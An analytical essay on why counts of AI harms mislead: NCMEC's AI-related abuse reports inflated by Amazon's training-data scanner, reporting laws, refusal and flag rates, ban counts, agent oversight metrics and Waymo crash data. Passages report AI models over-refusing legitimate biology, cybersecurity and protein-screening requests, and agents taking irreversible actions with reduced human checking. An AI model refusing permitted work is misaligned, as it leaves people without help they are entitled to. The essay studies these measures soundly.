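Surprisingly few people determine which incidents are recorded. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined an earlier copy and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of articles each, while most submitters had sent only one. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. One described stopping the search for articles about an incident when new ones were no longer interesting or time ran out. Richards and colleagues think the editors' own interests may explain a cluster of police cases, including seven about ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire. An apparent rise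 in police misuse could therefore result from one editor having more time to search.

### A million reports from one scanner

US law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police. Its reporting system, the CyberTipline, has a box companies can tick for generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists totals of 4,700 reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

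The public first heard about the jump in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports in six months under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper corrected the story a day later to say the figure included attempts to create such images as well as finished ones. The correction was also wrong, because Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and those had nothing to do with generating images.

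In January 2026, Bloomberg reporters found out what had happened. Their article, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), explains that Amazon was collecting material from the public web to train AI models. Before using it, the company compared each file's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse images and reported any matches, including inexact ones. A spokesperson said Amazon had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

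Amazon has since had people review the 1,098,047 reports from its training data. They confirmed 4,376 and rejected the other 99.6%, which the company retracted. The scanner had checked billions of files, so even a very low error rate produced far more false alarms than real finds.

This many false alarms make the formula for recorded events useless. Even the 4,376 confirmed images were old photographs and videos of abuse that Amazon found on the web and removed before training. They are evidence of terrible crimes, but no AI system committed or assisted in those crimes.

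A small audit would have quickly exposed the problem. Reviewers checking 1,000 randomly chosen reports could have expected to confirm about four. Instead, legislators and journalists believed for half a year that AI-generated abuse images had surged, and one Senate press release cited the *Times* article as evidence for a bill.

The company's totals show how much the apparent change in reports depends on such a review. Amazon and its subsidiaries filed 64,195 reports of all kinds in 2024 and 1,120,171 in 2025, more than seventeen times as many. Only 26,500 of the 2025 reports were of confirmed material, less than half the 2024 total. Neither comparison is fair, because the 2024 total may also include many false alarms. The AI division alone accounted for 30,759 of the 2024 reports.

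Amazon looked like the worst company partly because of how it chose to search its training data for suspected material. Google and OpenAI also found and reported such material in their training data, and Anthropic said it had reported none. Nobody can infer whose data was cleanest without knowing how much data each company scanned, and how loosely.

### The checkbox

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had suspected for months that Amazon's reports did not mean what the headlines said. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames NCMEC's reporting form as well as Amazon. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, the form's "Generative AI" box means that the file contains content believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies tick it for at least four things: a new AI-generated image, an old image in training data, a text prompt asking for abuse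 material, and a known image uploaded to a chatbot as part of a prompt. These reports look alike unless the company adds an explanation.

NCMEC had known about this ambiguity since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed its staff. It replied to the letter that it had begun a redesign that would take several years, but that a better form would help only if companies filled it in. Amazon's reports hadn't included the file, its fingerprint or where it came from. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

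A more detailed form would have separated training data from generated images, and that alone would have prevented the worst misunderstanding. But it would not have shown that 99.6% of the matches were wrong, which Amazon discovered only by having people check them.

Amazon says it improved its scanner in 2026 to cut the false positives. The number of AI-related reports may therefore fall by around a million this year, and crediting that fall to safer AI would be just as wrong.

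### What is left without Amazon

Taking 1.1 million from 1.5 million leaves 400,000 reports. NCMEC's own categories add up to less.

| AI-related reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate such material | 30,000 |
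| Users applying AI tools to an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Total | 330,000 |

Rounding explains little of the 70,000 difference. NCMEC gives each category as a minimum, but rounds only to the nearest thousand or so. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives the overall total as "more than" 1.5 million and doesn't explain the difference.

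NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI abuse material. It implies that this total is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so about four-fifths of it comes from the category without text prompts. NCMEC describes that category on one page as users altering or manipulating abuse files, and on another as users "engaging" or altering them. If "engaging" includes merely uploading a file, some of these people may not have been trying to generate anything.

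The growth rate also depends on whether Amazon's 2024 reports are counted. Comparing 330,000 with all 67,000 reports from 2024 gives a fivefold rise. But Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if it ticked the AI box on all of them, only about 36,000 of the 67,000 came from everyone else. Comparing 400,000 with 36,000 gives an elevenfold rise. The true figure is probably between these, well below the headline increase of more than twentyfold.

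Pfefferkorn therefore went too far in the other direction by concluding in the letter that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That conclusion relied on an NCMEC official's remark to Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". The breakdown that NCMEC published two months later is hard to reconcile with that remark, unless the official was thinking only of training data.

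A count of the images would be more informative. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 files from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them labelled only about 11,000 that way. So most of these files were identified as AI-generated only because NCMEC's staff reviewed them. Even this count could miss a growing share of cases, because as image generators improve, reviewers are more likely to mistake their output for photographs.

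### OpenAI's rise

OpenAI filed 947 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase.

Growth in users explains only a small part of this increase. Mengesha and colleagues collected weekly user figures for ChatGPT, including 300 million for January 2025. Linear interpolation between these figures suggests that its average audience for the first half of the year grew about two and a half times. Even fourfold growth would leave a roughly 20-fold increase in reports unexplained.

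That sounds like too much to explain without a surge in abuse, but several smaller changes could multiply together:

reports per user = uploads per user × share of uploads that are abusive × chance of detection × reports per detected upload

If each of the four factors slightly more than doubled, their product would rise 20-fold. New features that accept images would increase uploads, and a larger review team would increase detection. The number of reports per case could also change, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image and counts follow-up reports on serious cases separately. Only the second factor, the share of uploads that are abusive, measures how users behave. OpenAI has not published enough to estimate any of the four.

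The next year looks different. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. If ChatGPT kept at least the 850 million weekly users it had in December 2025, its average audience roughly doubled in that time, so reports per user fell by about 16%. Fewer people may have tried to misuse the system, but the company could equally have finished expanding its review team in 2025, or banned users could have moved to services that search less thoroughly for misuse.

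### When a law creates the trend

Laws can also change reporting effort. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which required companies that already had to report child sexual abuse images to also report child sex trafficking and online enticement (communicating with a child online to commit a sexual offence). It also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the Act.

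NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) attributes the rise in trafficking reports to the law, but also lists it among "sharp increases in new and evolving crimes". The law is the better explanation. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* finds that trafficking referrals rose about 260% from the first half of 2024 to the second, and that the rise was more uniform across countries than for other kinds of referral. An American law would affect reports about every country at once, because the same few platforms operate in all of them. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have surged everywhere in the same six months.

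The law had no single effect that could be estimated and divided out of later figures. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, trafficking reports rose 10.5-fold and enticement reports only 1.8-fold, although the law imposed the same duty to report both. Companies may already have been reporting much of the enticement voluntarily. Enticement reports then rose again, from about 520,000 in the first half of 2025 to roughly 880,000 in the second, with no further change in the law. Some companies may have been slow to comply, or enticement itself may have become more common.

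Children and adults who reported their own abuse to NCMEC filed more than 5,700 reports in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. The REPORT Act put no duty on them to report, so this increase suggests that companies' compliance with the law does not explain the whole rise in reports. However, publicity could have encouraged victims to come forward, and their reports were a tiny fraction of the 21.3 million that NCMEC received that year.

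New reporting laws will cause similar breaks in counts of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues describe these as the world's only such regimes as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government.

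Neither American law requires developers to make their reports public, and the EU has no mandate to pool and publish the ones it receives. The laws will therefore affect public counts indirectly. A developer that must report security breaches will build better systems for noticing them, and may then mention more of them in its own publications. Journalists may also learn of incidents through official investigations. An analyst who sees a jump in public counts in 2027 will need to check whether it is concentrated among the few companies and kinds of event that the new laws cover.

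### Drugs and hospitals

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In 2007 a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients, but not the active one, in a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand. Doctors and patients had reported a handful of side effects from the drug over some 30 years, but they reported well over a thousand in the next year and a half, as Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described in the *BMJ* in 2009. Faasse and colleagues later found that after television news covered the complaints, reports of the symptoms mentioned on air went up. Some patients were probably reporting symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, while others may have felt worse because they expected to. A widely covered lawsuit over a chatbot could likewise lead users to report harms they would otherwise have ignored, and conceivably make some feel worse because they expect to.

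The strongest reason not to treat a high count of reports as a sign of poor safety comes from hospitals. In a 2009 study of English hospitals, Hutchinson and colleagues found that those reporting more incidents tended to score better in staff surveys about safety culture. Ranking hospitals from fewest reports to most would therefore tend to put those with a poorer safety culture at the top. The study doesn't prove that hospitals with more reports are safer for patients, because it found no link between reporting rates and death rates.

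Staff are less likely to report incidents when they expect punishment. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries with established reporting systems and found that few used a single system both to learn from mistakes and to penalise the people responsible, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. An AI company also has an incentive to record fewer incidents if its count appears in a league table.

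### Measuring the effort

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample. Checking a sample of reports shows how many are false, and would have been enough in Amazon's case. To estimate how many harmful events went unreported, reviewers have to check a sample of the cases nobody reported.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month and a filter flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 30 harmful ones. They also read 10,000 conversations chosen at random from the 999,000 that the filter passed. Each harmful one they find there represents about 100 that the filter missed. If they find one, the estimated total goes from 30 to 130. If they find none, the filter could still have missed as many as 300. Audits of rare harms therefore have to be large or concentrate on the conversations most likely to be harmful. In the second case, the analyst has to weight each conversation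 to account for its chance of selection.

An audit also assumes that reviewers can recognise harm from a transcript and that they apply the same standard each time. They may not be able to tell from the transcript that a user followed dangerous advice a week later. The sample must also cover all use. If the company can't read conversations that users have deleted, and users delete the worst ones, the audit will underestimate the harm.

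Capture-recapture requires no access to the company's records. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch and tag some fish, return them to the lake, and see how many of the next catch have tags. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients. If one list has n₁ incidents, a second has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If journalists record 60 chatbot injuries in a year, court files record 40, and 12 are in both, then the court files include a fifth of the journalists' cases. They presumably include about a fifth of all injuries too, which makes the total about 40 × 5 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 injuries, so about 112 are missing from both.

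The main assumption is that appearing on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. Lawsuits attract journalists, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If the lawsuits had raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the formula would give 100. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair of lists, since both depend on the news. The estimate also excludes injuries that neither a journalist nor a court could ever learn about. Finally, the method assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition, and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same event.

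Reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife show how inaccurate the estimate can be. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that US reporting systems receive 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft. They add that air traffic staff were the source of 7% of the reports in the federal database and supplied extra details for another 7%, which other people had also reported. So for every 100 collisions in the database, air traffic staff reported 14, others reported 93, and 7 appear in both groups. The formula gives a total of 93 × 14 / 7 = 186, which would mean that the database holds only 54% of collisions. The discrepancy could arise because the database covers more kinds of aircraft than the 91% figure does, but more likely staff don't report a collision when they know the pilot already has. That reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high, whereas lawsuits would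 make it too low.

Holding the detection method constant can be enough to measure a trend. After introducing a new scanner, a company could keep running last year's scanner on a fixed random sample of files. If the old scanner flags 20 files in the sample and the new one flags 100, the analyst can divide the new scanner's count by five before comparing it with last year's. If Amazon had run its 2024 settings on some of its 2025 data, it could have told NCMEC how much of the increase came from changes to the scanner and how much from scanning more files.

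This works only while the ratio between the scanners stays at about five. People who trade in abuse material learn to alter files so that older scanners miss them, and users find new ways to get around a chatbot's filters. A method that never changes will therefore detect less each year. Companies would need to run the old and new methods side by side each time they change methods, and publish both counts.

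## What do refusal rates and flag rates measure?

Refusal rates and flag rates come from a company's own logs, so they don't depend on anyone filing a report. But neither measures harm. A refusal rate depends on what users ask for as well as how the model responds. When harm is rare, most flags are likely to be false alarms.

### One model, many refusal rates

A model's overall refusal rate is an average over the types of request it receives:

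refusal rate = sum over request types of (share of traffic × probability of refusal)

Suppose Model A refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 60% of sensitive ones, such as questions about poisons or computer viruses. Sensitive requests make up 5% of its traffic, so its overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%. Model B refuses 0.5% of ordinary requests and 50% of sensitive ones, so it is more permissive with both. But 20% of its traffic is sensitive, perhaps because hospitals and security firms use it, so its overall rate is 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 50% = 10.4%. Someone who saw only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that B is much more likely to refuse a given request.

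This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group changes direction when the groups are pooled. The usual remedy is standardisation, which applies both models' refusal probabilities to the same mix of requests.

| Traffic mix | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% sensitive | 3.95% | 2.98% |
| 20% sensitive | 12.8% | 10.4% |

B would refuse less than A on any mix, because it refuses a smaller share of each type of request. In other comparisons, the mix often determines which model refuses less. Suppose Model C refuses only 0.2% of ordinary requests but 70% of sensitive ones. C refuses less than A when 5% of requests are sensitive (3.69% of all requests) and more than A when 20% are (14.16%). Their overall refusal rates are equal when about 7.4% of requests are sensitive. A hospital choosing between them should therefore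 compare their refusal rates on the mix of requests its own staff would make.

Standardisation removes only the differences that the categories capture. If A's sensitive requests come mostly from teenagers asking about drugs, and B's from professionals testing their employers' security, the label "sensitive" covers two quite different sets of questions.

The rates reported for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, show how much the mix of prompts can change the result. Classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag risky prompts) screened what users typed, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model answered any prompt they flagged, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects figures from outside testers, who counted both refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis recorded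 fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, put the rate at about 35%, and Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All of these figures can be right, since the tests contain far more science than everyday traffic does. The rates also use different units, because one session can contain many requests.

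### Which requests deserved a refusal?

Even a standardised refusal rate doesn't show whether a model is safe. Suppose two chatbots receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous and should be refused. Both refuse 50 requests, or 5%. The first refuses 45 dangerous requests and 5 harmless ones, so it answers 5 dangerous requests. The second refuses 10 dangerous requests and 40 harmless ones, so it answers 40 dangerous requests.

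Someone therefore has to judge which requests deserved a refusal and count the two kinds of mistake separately. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, do this on test requests. In cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Both changes would have raised its overall refusal rate, though only the first is an improvement. For Claude Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of over-refusal among recent models. These tests hold the requests fixed, so they are better than traffic statistics for comparing models. But they can't show how much harm occurs in use, for the same reason that OpenAI's tests on difficult self-harm conversations couldn't.

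Whether a refusal is deserved depends partly on policy. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. A company may also choose to refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and said its classifiers would still block some benign uses. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect how dangerous the company thinks a wrong answer would be.

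Refusals also distort other statistics if analysts leave them out. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, asked language models to judge 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless controls. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxin stand-ins (76%) and 24 of the controls (7%). Of the 114 stand-ins it did judge, it called 28% hazardous. If refusals count as hazard calls, the figure is 83% of all 482 stand-ins.

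The 28% covers only the quarter of the stand-ins that the model was willing to judge, which is hardly a random sample. The 83% counts refusals as flags, but while a refusal would block a dangerous request, it doesn't prove that the model recognised the toxin. Counting refusals this way also raises the share of harmless controls wrongly called hazardous from 1.5% to 8%. The clearest report would give the numbers refused, judged correctly and judged wrongly, separately for toxins and controls.

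### Flags when harm is rare

A flag rate has two sources, the harmful conversations that a detector catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Prevalence is the share of conversations that are harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The table shows what happens in a million conversations, first if prevalence halves and then if the company loosens the detector's threshold so that the false-positive rate doubles.

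| | Harmful conversations | Caught | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% |
| Half as much harm | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 1.04% |
| Looser threshold | 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 2.09% |

Halving the harm barely changes the flag rate, but loosening the threshold nearly doubles it. A looser threshold would normally also catch more harm, but even if sensitivity rose to 95%, the flag rate would still be 2.09%.

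*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. A language model labels a random sample of posts every day. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Label errors therefore tend to push the estimate up. Pinterest treats any sudden rise as suspect until it has rerun the automated labelling on the same posts and experts have checked the supposed violations that most affect the estimate.

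Pinterest also reduces the labelling needed to audit rare harms by sampling widely viewed and risky-looking posts more often and weighting the results accordingly. For the same amount of labelling, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. Because the sample doesn't depend on which posts the company removes, a change in enforcement doesn't automatically change the estimate. Across the policies that Dobi and colleagues examined, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

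AI companies often change their detectors, sometimes drastically. According to Constantin, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. In August the company rewrote the rules its classifier follows, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. On a chart of flags, that would look like a sharp drop in dangerous biology questions. The 85% drop also doesn't show that the new classifier is better, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have cut fallbacks by 100%. To judge the change, one would also need to know how many dangerous questions each version catches.

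A newer detection method makes models harder to compare. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. If Anthropic replaces the model, it also replaces the detector. A more capable model may detect more misuse, so its flag rate could rise even if its users behaved as before. Using a single detector for both models' conversations is one way to avoid this.

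Zhang and colleagues report that on Fable 5 self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes, so it isn't the sensitivity in the formula. Suppose the stronger classifier catches half of all harmful conversations and its flags are all correct. Self-assessment then catches at least 39% of the harmful conversations (78% of that half), but it could catch up to 89% if it also found everything the stronger classifier missed. It does find some of what was missed, because since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

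### Correcting the flag rate

If the detector's error rates are known, an analyst can work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now use it for AI systems that grade other AI systems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the flag-rate formula for prevalence:

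prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives the correct prevalence, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the analyst thinks that rate is 0.9%, the estimated prevalence is 0.21%, about double the true value, and if the analyst thinks it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to measure how often reviewers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. This avoids an impossible answer, but an estimate of zero doesn't mean there is no harm.

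Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 conversations that people have checked and found to be harmless. Even then, the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from zero to twice the true value.

The correction also becomes unstable when the detector is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can then grow sharply. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, each percentage point of error in the flag rate changes the estimated prevalence by 10 points.

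*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one dataset, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about how common defects are. This is right if the judge detects some kinds of defect and always misses others. If it had caught a random fifth of all defects, a long run without flags would have been good evidence that defects were rare.

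The correction assumes that the detector's error rates are the same across everything it examines, but they may differ. Nurses ask alarming but legitimate questions about overdoses, so a detector may have a higher false-positive rate on their conversations than on other people's. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates on a random subset of the same sample that produced the estimate, because rates measured on whatever test set is available can be wrong for that sample.

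Trends are a little easier to interpret. If the false-positive rate is constant, it cancels when the analyst subtracts one month's flag rate from the next, and a company with tens of millions of conversations could detect the drop from 1.09% to 1.04%. But if more nurses joined and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.045%, the flag rate wouldn't fall, even though harm had halved.

### Eleven million banned accounts

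Ban counts are an even less direct measure of harm, because a company first has to detect a violation and then decide what to do about it. Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
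| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The definition changed partway through. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which cover the first two periods, refer only to violations of the Usage Policy, the company's rules about what people may do with Claude. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the January edition, adds violations of the terms of service and of the policy on which countries Anthropic serves. The count could now include someone who used Claude harmlessly from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

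The wider definition can't explain the nearly eightfold jump in 2026, because the July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) uses it too. Growth in users, better detection, a campaign against fake accounts or a real surge in misuse could each have contributed. Anthropic doesn't give the reasons for the bans. It also doesn't give the number of active accounts, so outsiders can't calculate even a crude ban rate. One spammer who opens a thousand accounts could also add a thousand bans to the total.

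Appeals provide a little information about mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of the number of appeals, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. The rise may mean that the company made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more lenient. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate. Anthropic received only about one appeal for every 29 bans in 2026, and people who think a ban was unfair are presumably more likely to appeal than people running fake accounts.

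### Agents, harder tasks and more trusting users

For AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code or using other tools, the case mix changes partly because people give better agents longer and riskier work. Suppose an old and a new agent each handle 10,000 sessions. A simple session takes 10 actions and a complex one takes 200. The old agent needs two minutes for a simple session and an hour for a complex one, and the new agent works twice as fast.

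| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events in simple sessions | 45 in 9,000 | 24 in 6,000 |
| Harmful events in complex sessions | 80 in 1,000 | 200 in 4,000 |
| Harmful events per 100 sessions | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 actions | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Harmful events per 100 hours | 9.6 | 10.7 |

The new agent is safer on both simple and complex tasks, but its rate of harmful events per session is 79% higher. Its rate per hour is 11% higher, partly because it does more in an hour. Its rate per action is 40% lower. Standardising to the old agent's tasks gives 86 harmful events for the new agent and 125 for the old one, a 31% reduction, which is the relevant figure for choosing an agent to do the same work. For measuring how the new agent's release changed total harm, the harder tasks are part of its effect, and adjusting for them would hide the rise from 125 events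 to 224.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence of how real tasks and users change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. After mid-January the stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was because many new users had joined, doubling the total by mid-February, and because people had returned from holiday projects to office work.

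By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can choose to approve all its actions automatically. In the same study, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

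Part of the difference may come from which users stay. The study covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025 and appeared five months later, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use a coding agent that much probably differed from casual users from the start, and they may give it harder tasks. The comparison doesn't show that any individual user became more trusting.

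The interruption rate depends partly on who is using the agent, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of the agent's failures. If new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%, the overall rate is 7% when each group accounts for half of all turns. If more people then join and new users account for three-quarters of turns, the overall rate falls to 6%, although neither the agent nor any user has changed.

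Approvals are no better as a measure of oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who must approve every step eventually stop paying close attention. Among the company's business customers more broadly, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. Errors on complex tasks may therefore go unnoticed more often, so the recorded harm rate could fall as people give agents harder work.

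Small rates per action can also add up over a long session. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those actions were spread evenly, about 8% of 10-action sessions would include at least one, compared with 80% of 200-action sessions. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but we can't tell how much from a sample of individual actions. Such a sample also gives a 200-action session twenty times the weight of a 10-action one, so longer tasks increasingly dominate the average as people delegate more of them.

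## How far can adjustment go? The evidence from self-driving cars

Adjustment works well when somebody has recorded the harm, the exposure and the circumstances of both, and the records for driving come closer to this than those for other uses of AI. The best independent estimate puts the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars about two-thirds below that of human drivers, and most of the obvious objections do not undermine it. Tesla's figures for its driver-assistance system are much weaker evidence, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and the company can adjust for little of what affects that choice.

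Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, so analysts don't have to rely on press databases, which barely track even California's own collision reports. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Human drivers in the same cities are a natural comparison group, because the police record many of their crashes and the government estimates their mileage. Studies of chatbots lack such a group, because nobody keeps comparable records on people who take their troubles to a friend instead.

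### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published its comparison of Waymo with human drivers in July 2026. The main difficulty was that people and companies report crashes differently. About half of all crashes, and a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But companies had to report almost any contact, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

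Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore cut the company reports down to the kind of crash that people report.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports on highly automated cars, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
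| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the Waymo car | 64 |

The researchers got from 736 to 159 by reading the companies' descriptions and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. They accepted an answer when two of the three agreed, and discussed the rest.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles in this period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 901,525 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of which crashes to count affects the estimate far more.

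| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample of 736 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is the wrong comparison because the federal reports include even minor bumps, while the police statistics include only crashes serious enough for a police report. Dividing the federal reports by Waymo's mileage and comparing the result with police statistics makes the cars look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. The choice between the other two rows is a matter of judgment, and the researchers chose the one less favourable to Waymo.

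Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against the companies' notes on whether the police were involved. The notes mentioned police in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The researchers infer that their count is, if anything, too high. But 16% of the 577 crashes they discarded is about 92, and adding those from the other two groups gives about 180 crashes involving police, more than the 159 they kept. This doesn't prove that the count is too low, because an officer who stops to look at a stranded robotaxi may not file a report. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

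### Matching the cities

Matching means comparing cases that are alike in the characteristics that matter. IIHS used crash and mileage data for human drivers from the urban areas and years in which Waymo operated, and left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
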